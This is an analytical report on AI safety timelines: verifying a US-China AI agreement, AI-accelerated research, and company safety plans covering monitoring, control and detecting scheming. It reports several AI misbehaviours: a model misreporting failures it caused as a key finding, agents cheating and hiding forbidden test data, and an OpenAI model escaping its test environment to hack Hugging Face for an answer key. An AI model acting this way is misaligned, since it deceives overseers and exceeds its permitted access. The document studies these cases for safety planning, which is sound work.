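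Halstead's August forecast implies a 20% to 40% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after the start of 2031. Multiplying this by Guest's 40% chance of serious negotiations gives an 8% to 16% chance that an agreement following his four-year schedule is signed before the Automated Coder arrives. This calculation assumes that the Automated Coder's arrival date is unrelated to whether serious negotiations happen, and it takes for granted that the risk awareness moments happen in January 2027.

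The 6 to 12 months allowed after signature may be too short. The Centre pointed out that treaty bodies often begin work quickly, but treaties can take years to enter into force. Countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. They signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and set up its preparatory commission the same year, but the treaty has never entered into force. Guest thought it 70% likely that countries would either bring an AI agreement into force or mostly follow it within six months of signing, because frightened governments would not want to wait. If the agreement took as long to enter into force as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, his four-year schedule would end in the spring of 2035.

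### What countries can verify now

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to check. Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, few companies make the best ones, and the data centres are large and use a lot of electricity. Some methods for checking computing power are much further developed than others.

| What a country wants to know | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
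| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, electricity use and intelligence | Available now |
| How many chips a known site has | Sales records, serial numbers and visits | Available now, with access |
| Whether anyone has moved or opened equipment | Seals and cameras like those at nuclear sites | Available, but needs adapting |
| Whether a site is training models or only running them | Measurements of power use and traffic between chips | Needs research to withstand cheating |
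| Whether a training run followed the rules | Training records that inspectors can test | Needs research |
| What a chip has done, without a visit | Secure logs built into the chip | Needs new or modified hardware |
| Whether researchers have found a better training method | Interviews, informants and spies | No reliable method |

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal, which resembles the agreement Guest studied, describes how inspectors might test training records. Each chip would occasionally save a small trace of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training and show that the traces came from a permitted run. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the run to check that the record was genuine.

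Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips and inspectors examined 300 chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one of them would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the run used only 0.1% of the chips, the chance would fall to 26%, so inspectors would need a larger sample. No sample would help if the chips had been smuggled into a site the inspectors didn't know about.

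Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart concluded in a 2024 report for MIRI that many of the ideal verification methods were not yet technically feasible. A team at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimated that the missing parts would take a few years to develop with serious effort. Plan A allows less time, one to two years, for developing the technology to monitor data centres.

These years delay an agreement only if the work starts late. If development takes three years and begins in January 2027, the tools are ready at the start of 2030, a year before the signing date in Guest's schedule. If governments wait until the signing to pay for the tools, they are ready in 2034. Guest therefore rated work on monitoring computing power as the most promising preparation to begin before politicians were ready to negotiate.

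Waiting also makes verification harder, because better training methods reduce the computing power that a given model needs. Suppose they cut it to a third each year. A training run that needed 100,000 chips in January 2027 would need about 1,200 four years later, when countries would be signing the agreement under Guest's schedule. Satellites can find a data centre that holds 100,000 chips, but 1,200 could fit inside an ordinary warehouse. Negotiators would therefore have to keep lowering the limit on training runs, and inspectors would have to look in many more places.

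### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart were still hopeful, because better access can often substitute for missing technology. If chips can't keep secure logs, inspectors stationed at a data centre can count them, compare the records of each job with the site's electricity use, and question the engineers. They can also check that the cables between groups of chips are too slow for the groups to train one large model together.

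Inspections require a lot of people. Keeping two inspectors on duty at a site around the clock takes about ten people, allowing for shifts and leave. If two countries each had 100 sites to inspect, each would need to send the other about 1,000 inspectors. They would have to understand AI training well enough to notice a false record, and AI companies pay highly for people with that knowledge.

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle. The inspectors would be a rival state's officials, the people SL5 is meant to keep out. The host could escort inspectors, take away their electronic devices, and have them read records on a computer that both countries had checked and that never left the site. But inspectors would still remember what they saw, and a good idea for training a model may be short enough to memorise, so a country could lose its most valuable methods by complying with the agreement. Secure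 logs would help because inspectors could use them to confirm that a run was permitted without learning how it worked.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The process then had to start again under President Trump. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026.

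The United States and China held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a White House summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would count as serious. In the official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue.

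US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly a week after Bessent's speech who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

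Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that they also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but Bessent's account the next day covered only military use. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

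The countries took only six months to go from agreeing to talk to a promise between their leaders. But nothing they have agreed to limits training, so negotiations of the kind Guest studied have not begun, and a timeline that starts in January 2027 is optimistic. The promise about military decisions does resemble one of his suggestions for preparing for such negotiations, which was that countries might build trust by making and keeping commitments on less important matters, such as autonomous weapons. It is hard to say how much trust this promise will build, since neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping it.

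The United States and China still have big disputes over chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

Chips could also help make a deal possible. Guest thought one worried country might persuade a less worried one to join by offering it something else, and the United States could offer better chips. But that offer may be losing its value. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip it can buy under licence, while it tries to build its own supply, though he thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. As they catch up, the United States will have less to offer,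 and records from American chipmakers will cover a smaller share of China's computing power.

### Whether fear would speed up negotiations

Frightened governments may negotiate much faster than history suggests. Guest's four-year estimate already allows for this, so subtracting more time for the same reason would count the effect twice.

The best example is what followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The final round of talks took less than two weeks, but the three countries had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so they had years of work to draw on. They also left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty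 than before it, nearly all of them underground.

Negotiators could save time on an AI agreement in the same way, by exempting whatever inspectors can't yet check, such as smaller training runs and research on algorithms. Developers would then have good reason to put more effort into both.

Fear can also make an agreement less likely if leaders are more afraid of each other than of AI. Bessent, for instance, said American companies needed to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Guest added that even leaders in a hurry might delay signing until they knew which measures would work.

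Even if the two governments began negotiating in January 2027 and needed only a year, the shortest time the Bristol author guessed, they would not sign until the start of 2028. That would be too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, in which case they would need some kind of deal within months.

### What an unverified deal can protect

A deal that quick would probably be informal, with verification to follow. In late 1958, for example, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated, without a treaty or inspectors. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. If a pause in frontier training began in January 2027 and lasted as long, it would end in late 2029, when a three-year programme to develop verification tools would be almost finished.

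A great advantage of the nuclear pause was that the countries could detect most large tests from abroad. They had no such check on compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 without providing for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

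Secret AI training would be closer to the biological case, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Foreign governments can see new construction, large shipments of chips and public releases of models, so even an informal deal could restrain those. It would do much less to stop a company or government from automating AI research in an existing data centre, which is the main danger a transition plan has to control. Spies or employees might expose the work, but perhaps not until it was nearly finished.

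An unverified promise is more likely to hold if each country would want to keep it anyway. Generals have their own reasons for not letting AI start a major operation without them, so the Shenzhen commitment may hold without inspectors. A limit on training is less likely to hold unverified, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead.

Mutual suspicion could also end an informal deal even if nobody cheated. If, for illustration, the deal had a 2% chance of collapsing each month, it would have a 62% chance of lasting two years and a 48% chance of lasting three. With a 5% monthly chance of collapse, those figures would fall to 29% and 16%. Governments that wanted to replace the deal with a verified agreement would therefore have to start developing verification tools and training inspectors at once. If they waited and the deal collapsed, a country that had kept its word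 could be behind one that had kept training AI models in secret.

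## Whether money, emergency powers and AI labour can shorten lead times

An informal pause that could collapse at any time would give governments a strong reason to hurry. They could spend more, use emergency powers and use AI labour. The argument that safeguards would fail together assumes that these measures would not be enough to, for example, cut a six-year job to two years.

### What extra money buys

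Schedule compression means shortening a project without reducing what it has to deliver. Managers can pay for more staff, equipment or overtime on the critical path, which is called crashing. They can also fast-track the project by starting one step before the previous one is finished. For example, a government could train inspectors while legislators are still debating the law, then retrain some of them if the law changes.

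Each month saved usually costs more than the last, because managers start with the cheapest ways to save time. Adding people can even slow the work down. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the job from staff who would otherwise be doing it, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Doubling a team from 10 people to 20 raises the number of pairs who might need to communicate from 45 to 190.

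Suppose a manager doubles a ten-person team that has three months of work left, and for the first three months the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the original staff's time. The remaining work then takes three and three-quarter months instead of three. With two years of work left, the same hiring would save almost ten months. Money therefore saves the most time early in a project, and a sudden change in the forecast may come when it saves very little. Forethought expects a shortage of talent rather than funding if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, because new projects need time to train people.

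Some steps are hard to shorten either by adding resources (crashing) or by overlapping them with other steps (fast-tracking). Elections usually happen on fixed dates, and one government can't conclude a treaty until another agrees to it. Extra investigators can clear a backlog of security checks, but they still have to wait for former employers to answer.

### What Operation Warp Speed had to start from

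The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up the development of Covid-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised two of them that December, eleven months after scientists in China published the virus's genome. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

The programme relied heavily on fast-tracking. It paid companies to manufacture doses before trials had shown that the vaccines worked, so it would have wasted the money if they had failed. It also supported six candidates, only two of which were ready by the end of the year. Regulators used emergency powers to let people receive the vaccines before full approval.

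But much of the slow work was already done. Researchers had been developing mRNA vaccines for decades, and scientists studying MERS, a related disease, had learned to stabilise the protein that these vaccines target. Moderna had a design within days of seeing the genome and began its first human trial in March, two months before Warp Speed existed. The government could also use networks of clinics that had tested vaccines against HIV and other diseases.

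Even then, the trials had to wait until enough volunteers caught the disease, and regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the final dose. Distribution fell behind schedule. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then.

The closest equivalent among AI safeguards is post-quantum cryptography, because NIST finished the first standards before companies urgently needed them. Verifying an AI agreement has no such head start, since several of the methods still need research. Warp Speed also offered companies large contracts for something most of the public wanted, whereas limits on frontier AI would cost companies money.

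Emergency powers mainly remove the wait for permission. In June 2026 they let US officials take two AI models off the market within days, but they can't give a government experienced examiners.

### How much AI labour could save

AI labour could speed up many steps at once without the delays of hiring. The gain depends on how much of the project AI can't speed up, as the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out for computer programs in 1967. Amdahl's law, applied to a project, is:

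new time = old time × (share AI can't speed up + share it can ÷ speed-up)

If AI makes 80% of a four-year project ten times faster, the project takes:

4 × (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.1 years

If AI makes half of a four-year project ten times faster, the project still takes 2.2 years. Even infinitely fast AI would leave two years of work, or 0.8 years if it could speed up 80% of the project. These percentages are shares of time on the critical path, so speeding up a hundred quick tasks may save less time than shortening one long wait.

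To cut a safeguard's lead time from six years to two, AI would have to make about 74% of the work on the critical path ten times faster. If AI made the work only three times faster, it would have to speed up every step. Speeding up that much of the work is possible for a software project, but much harder for a project that requires passing a law or constructing a building.

### What AI labour achieved in 2026

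OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well coding agents do the company's own research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

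Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers complained about the agents' judgement, and when they sampled ideas from GPT-6 Astra's development, they credited those ideas to people. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

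Speeding up tasks does not necessarily speed up a project as much. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Those who used every generation of tools, up to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

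Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and managing releases. A four-year project would take 1.4 years if it sped up as much as commits did, but 3.1 years if it sped up only as much as releases did. The study leaves out software that companies build for internal use, and few of these developers were working in an emergency. A team building a safeguard to an urgent deadline might reorganise its reviews around AI, but it should not skip them.

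Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

In an earlier round in October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't necessarily put AI 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements and somebody still has to find and fix each mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, which a busy safety team might have believed.

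These results will soon be out of date. Epoch AI has already partly automated one of its chart-making tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI can now complete 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects to a standard clients would accept, up from 2.5% when the test came out. For a transition plan, these results matter less than which steps would stay slow even if AI did all the office work perfectly.

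### Which steps would stay slow

| Safeguard | What AI can speed up | What AI can't easily speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Writing code, running experiments, checking proofs | Deciding what to measure and whether results apply to stronger models |
| Security | Finding software flaws, designing and testing defences | Constructing buildings, manufacturing chips, vetting staff |
| Public support | Analysing polls, drafting campaign material | Winning elections, earning voters' trust |
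| Laws and institutions | Drafting laws and technical standards | Winning votes, hiring officials, settling court cases |
| International agreement | Drafting texts, looking for compromises, developing monitoring software | Building trust between states, negotiating access for inspectors |

AI labour could speed up alignment research the most, and probably laws and agreements the least. If drafting and analysis make up a fifth of a six-year effort to create a regulator, AI that did them instantly would still leave 4.8 years. Legislators spend most of their time on disagreements, and a better draft helps only with those about the draft itself.

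Amdahl's law applies to a fixed set of steps, but AI might find a plan with fewer slow steps. For example, if it designed reliable monitoring tools for existing chips, countries would not have to wait for new chips. Capable robots could eventually speed up construction too, but many would have to be built first.

### Help that arrives close to the deadline

AI that can do most of this work may arrive only shortly before people need the safeguards. Suppose a four-year research programme begins in January 2027, and in January 2029 AI becomes able to do 80% of the remaining work ten times faster. The last two years of research would then take less than seven months, and the programme would finish in July 2029 instead of January 2031. But if researchers needed the results before using AI that capable, the results would still be more than six months late.

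The same AI would also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) argues that running alignment experiments requires much the same abilities as automating other AI research. Conceptual work, such as deciding what alignment means and how to measure it, is harder to automate because there is no clear test of progress.

Suppose alignment and capabilities research would each have taken four years. If AI makes 80% of the capabilities work ten times faster but only 50% of the alignment work, capabilities research takes 1.1 years and alignment research takes 2.2. Alignment research then finishes much sooner than planned, but 13 months after the systems it was supposed to make safe are ready.

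People also have to be able to trust the AI's research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps show that the next is safe, and the next then joins the research. The paper argues that this plan could go disastrously wrong even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work.

One reason is that alignment researchers can't safely test whether an AI would do serious harm if it had the chance. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it means. If developers train AI to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people are worst at noticing. Copies of one model also share their training, so many of their studies could contain the same mistake and seem to confirm one another.

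AI research requires checking, and mathematics gives an example with lower stakes. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of AI-generated results in October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can correct papers after publication, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anybody finds the error.

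### The case for automated alignment research

Optimists reply that AI can begin with faults that people already know how to measure, and doesn't have to solve the whole alignment problem at once. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents this approach as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

The best evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents could train a model for about half an hour, see its scores and try again. They found methods that reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to a test the agents had not seen.

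Experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour against $150 for a person. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Still, a company could run thousands of such agents at once. Chen and colleagues also found that starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

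Monitors also found that the agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and that some tried to hide their use of forbidden test data. That rate is manageable when a separate test can show whether a method works, as this experiment was deliberately set up to allow. It would be more worrying in research without such a test.

AI can also speed up some theoretical work. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reports that a researcher at the safety startup Resolution used agents to turn a difficult theorem, relevant to how AI models learn, into a form that a computer could check. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000. It followed a 112-page plan based closely on existing mathematics, so it is better evidence that AI can build on a theory than that it can invent the missing theory.

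This suggests dividing the work between AI and people. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes giving AI the problems with a score anyone can check, so that people have more time to choose what to measure and study the dangers. The problem Bowkis and colleagues describe would remain, but the scarcest researchers would be working on it.

How far alignment research could catch up depends on how long developers can use strong AI before building something much stronger, which might be less than six months in a short takeoff. If AI made all the research ten times faster, six months would produce five years' worth of progress. If it sped up only 80% of the research that much, six months would produce about 21 months' worth, and if it sped up half, about 11.

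Developers could lengthen that period by slowing down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to do so voluntarily. With AI speeding up 80% of the research, each extra month would give alignment researchers about three and a half months of progress, but diplomats waiting for another government's answer would still gain only a month.

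## Safety plans written for transformative AI around 2027

Most safety plans written for the early arrival of advanced AI rely on AI labour of this kind. They assume that people probably can't finish the research in time, so they aim to make the first very capable AI trustworthy enough to do the rest. A few plans aim to delay that AI instead, which would give every safeguard more time. Plans that try to meet the deadline have to cut lead times or do without some safeguards.

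Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, the safety researcher Josh Clymer, and Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, all planned how to have safety measures ready in case transformative AI arrived around 2027. The AI Futures Project's Plan A aims to delay transformative AI, and a companion roadmap advises a responsible AI company on what to do if governments make no deal.

| Plan | Assumes | Puts first | Gives up |
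|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman's checklist (2024) | Human-level AI probably arrives this decade | Keeping a safety-minded company near the frontier | Planning for the period after superhuman AI |
| Hobbhahn (January 2025) | AGI by 2027 and at most three months' delay | Security, and catching an AI that deceives its developers | New laws, treaties and most theoretical research |
| Clymer (January 2025) | AI can automate AI research within three years | Preparing to use AI for safety research | Slowing down early |
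| Plan A (July 2026) | The United States and China can reach a deal | Verification and open research | Trade secrets and much of the American lead |
| Company roadmap | A responsible company leads by 1 to 12 months | Spending most of that lead on a pause | A high degree of safety |

### Hobbhahn's plan for a three-month delay

Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, imagines a company that sincerely expects to build AGI by 2027 and will follow his advice if it delays the company by no more than three months. He defines AGI as AI that could replace a top researcher at the company with no loss of ability. His forecast has held up fairly well. He expected that in 2026 AI would reliably do machine-learning tasks that take a person eight hours. AI could do three-hour tasks in April 2026 and, at the pace of improvement METR has measured, would have reached eight-hour tasks by September.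 In October, however, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of OpenAI's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks.

Hobbhahn sets two minimum goals. By the time AI can replace a top researcher, the company has to protect its models and research secrets to at least SL4, the level meant to stop routine operations by leading states. Otherwise a thief could run the model without its safeguards, or the model could copy itself out of the company's systems. The company also has to ensure that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, isn't successfully scheming, or secretly working against its developers. A company that met both goals could use this AI to do 100 years of safety research in less than one, then use the results to align and protect the next model.

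He divides the work into two layers and considers everything in the top layer essential. In that layer, developers keep a model's written reasoning readable and true to what the model is doing, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary use. Automated monitors check the reasoning and the model's actions. As a backup, developers use an approach called control, which restricts what the model can do on the assumption that it is hostile and its reasoning may be misleading. Control becomes the main defence if the reasoning stops being readable. The top layer also includes better tests, a better understanding of how scheming develops, and strong security.

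The lower layer contains improved alignment training, interpretability and other basic research, published safety plans, and a culture in which all staff put safety first. Hobbhahn ranks basic research low because a company with two or three years can't count on a breakthrough. He also doubts that a company could carry out all the SL5 recommendations in that time.

He leaves out government action because he wanted a plan that works in bad conditions. He assumes that there will be no major new laws or treaties and that nobody will be willing to stop racing. He also points out an inconsistency in his plan, since a company that refuses to lose more than three months might also refuse to pay double for readable reasoning.

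### How many of the measures a company needs

Rohin Shah, first author of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, broadly liked the plan but objected to calling every item in the top layer necessary. Taken literally, Hobbhahn's wording implies that catastrophe would be very likely if a company kept its model's reasoning readable and monitored it but had no backup. Shah thought these measures would very likely be enough to stop the first research-accelerating AI from scheming successfully, though he was less sure about what came later. He also thought things could go well without SL4, even if only by luck. Hobbhahn conceded the point and clarified that he meant leaving out an item creates more risk than he thinks humanity should accept.

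If every item were necessary, losing any one would ruin the plan. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticizes Google DeepMind's strategy for this, listing eight conditions that all have to hold. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. But one of the eight can be met in several ways, which makes it easier to meet than it looks. For example, the strategy can work if the first AI researcher is aligned, or if people can easily spot that it isn't. Monitoring and control similarly back each other up, so if Shah is right, Hobbhahn's plan can still work without one of them.

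### An alternative that starts with government

A reader of Hobbhahn's post noted that it leaves out much of the work that might get the government involved, and sketched a plan centred on it. Researchers would demonstrate dangerous capabilities to officials, and people who had practised answering objections would explain the risks to senior policymakers. Others would draft what a suddenly worried government would need, including designs for a joint AI project, methods of verifying an agreement, and advice for trailing companies if one pulls far ahead. The reader thought the government might well act, since it had passed the Patriot Act soon after the September 2001 attacks.

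The US government's withdrawal of two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 supported the reader's view. The government had no published criteria and too few expert reviewers, which are the sort of gaps the reader's plan was meant to fill. Hobbhahn correctly predicted that no major treaty or American law would arrive by then, but wrongly inferred that governance would hardly change.

### Clymer's Magma and Bowman's checklist

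Clymer wrote his plan for Magma, a fictional developer that is at most a few months behind the frontier and cares only about preventing extreme catastrophes. He assumed that vastly superhuman AI might follow within a year of automated AI research. Even so, he advised Magma to build more capable AI as fast as it could until AI had roughly tripled the speed of Magma's software research. He argued that models before that point are probably too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe, and that rivals wouldn't slow down if Magma did. Better models would also bring Magma money, influence and AI labour.

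During this period, safety work should slow Magma by no more than about 5%, and most of it should be preparation. Magma would warn the public, learn how to get reliable safety research out of AI, and prepare extreme security measures. Clymer expected most safety research to happen late. If AI made that research ten times faster for eight months, it would produce more than six years' worth of work.

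Once AI has tripled the speed of software research, Magma should join a long coordinated pause if one is possible. If no pause is possible, it should go on to automate its research, unless it is falling decisively behind, in which case it should stop competing and put its resources into safety research and public warnings. One reader doubted that this would achieve much. They guessed that the other main developers and governments had about a 15% chance of listening if the leading company shut down and explained why, and expected them to ignore a company that wasn't in the lead.

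Anthropic may already have passed Clymer's threshold. He estimated that tripling the speed of software research would make overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast, and the AI Futures Project interpreted METR's November findings as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Clymer admits that his threshold is fairly arbitrary, but by his reckoning, if Magma were in Anthropic's position, it should now be deciding when to slow down.

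In Bowman's checklist, the company first prepares, then has roughly human-level AIs do much of the remaining safety research, and finally lives with superhuman AI. He lists no tasks for the last stage, because by then the company either has solved the main problems or is unlikely to recover from a major error. Staying close to the frontier is perhaps his top priority during preparation, since safety researchers need to study the newest models. He also wants the company to prepare its finances and staff for a pause that might have no fixed end.

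A reader objected that Bowman schedules protection against the most capable states too late. Bowman calls for it once human-level AI exists, but the reader argued that a model that made AI research more than five times faster would be an obvious target before that protection was in place. The reader also wanted a delay of perhaps five years or more between human-level AI and anything far beyond it, but Bowman gives no plan for slowing down at that point.

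### What companies had done by the end of 2026

Nearly two years after Hobbhahn and Clymer wrote, companies had gone furthest with the measures that also helped their business.

| Measure | Who asked for it | Grade | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safety-minded company near the frontier | Bowman, Clymer | Done | Anthropic's models are among the most capable |
| Keep models' reasoning readable | Hobbhahn | Partly done | Four companies say they avoid designs that hide it, but training has sometimes interfered with it |
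| Monitor and contain models | All three | Partly done | OpenAI tightened its controls after failures |
| Understand and detect scheming | Hobbhahn | Partly done | Researchers can detect some test awareness, but cannot rule out hidden scheming |
| Reach SL4 | Hobbhahn, Bowman | Missing | Most leading companies were probably between SL2 and SL3 |
| Prepare security against the most capable states | Clymer, Bowman | Partly done | A draft SL5 standard exists, but no company has said it meets it |
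| Use AI for safety research | All three | Partly done | Agents can reduce faults that people know how to measure |
| Make interpretability strong enough for firm assurances | Bowman | Missing | The tools are useful but incomplete |
| Be ready to pause | Hobbhahn, Bowman | Partly done | OpenAI paused twice, briefly, while Anthropic dropped its commitment |
| Let outsiders examine safety claims | Hobbhahn, Bowman | Partly done | Evaluators work inside two companies, which can redact their reports |

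The evidence on readable reasoning comes from *Total research transparency would be nice* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), by a METR staff member. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta told METR that they did not use designs that let a model reason in something other than ordinary language. But several companies have reported accidentally training on the reasoning itself, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. METR also had to justify each question in advance, so it couldn't simply ask the companies to describe their training in detail.

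In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face in search of an answer key, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The incident supports Hobbhahn's earlier proposal that companies put their most sensitive monitors on AI agents working inside the company, ahead of ordinary chatbots.

SL4 is the most serious gap because it is one of Hobbhahn's two minimum goals. Nobody can tell yet whether his other goal will be met, because AI has not sped up research tenfold and developers would not know if a model were scheming successfully. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know that it had succeeded. It therefore planned to detect and correct misaligned models, which works only if they show visible signs of misalignment.

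### How Plan A would move the deadline

Kokotajlo thinks three months is far too short. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argued that a capable, misaligned AI could hide its faults until it was too late to fix them. Developers might also have to stop and repeat training several times before reaching superintelligence. He doubts that humans alone could solve alignment even in a decade, but thinks that large numbers of trustworthy, human-level AIs might do it in a few years.

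Plan A is meant to provide that decade. It has four principles:

1. Countries prohibit a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research.
2. Companies publish their AI research, while customers' conversations stay private.
3. Many companies and countries get access to advanced AI, so that no small group controls it.
4. Countries can reverse the build-up of computing power if the deal collapses.

The last principle is needed because chips keep accumulating during a slowdown. If the deal broke down after several years, the race would restart with perhaps 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. Countries would therefore destroy the data centres built since the deal, which would return them to roughly where they started.

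The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead with them. A defender of the plan, replying to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, added that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal.

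In the mid-2030s, when countries pause AI development at the level of the best human experts, they keep the AIs in closed data centres. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and refer anything suspicious to people. If the alignment research succeeds, in about 2040 governments give aligned AIs the final say over a few critical matters, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy. If the research hasn't succeeded by then, the pause can continue.

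The plan advises against going much slower, because any deal is expected to fail eventually. New START, the last US–Russian treaty limiting nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Better chips and training methods would also make secret projects easier each year.

Shorter timelines have made Plan A's own schedule less workable. In the story, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the new president acts in 2029. When Kokotajlo gave the interview in July 2026, his median for the full automation of AI research was already the end of 2028. By November, his group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. For the deal to come before then, it would have to be made roughly two years earlier than in the story, under the current president.

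The authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan were adopted. Together, these estimates give a chance of about 4–17% that countries adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe.

### Objections to Plan A

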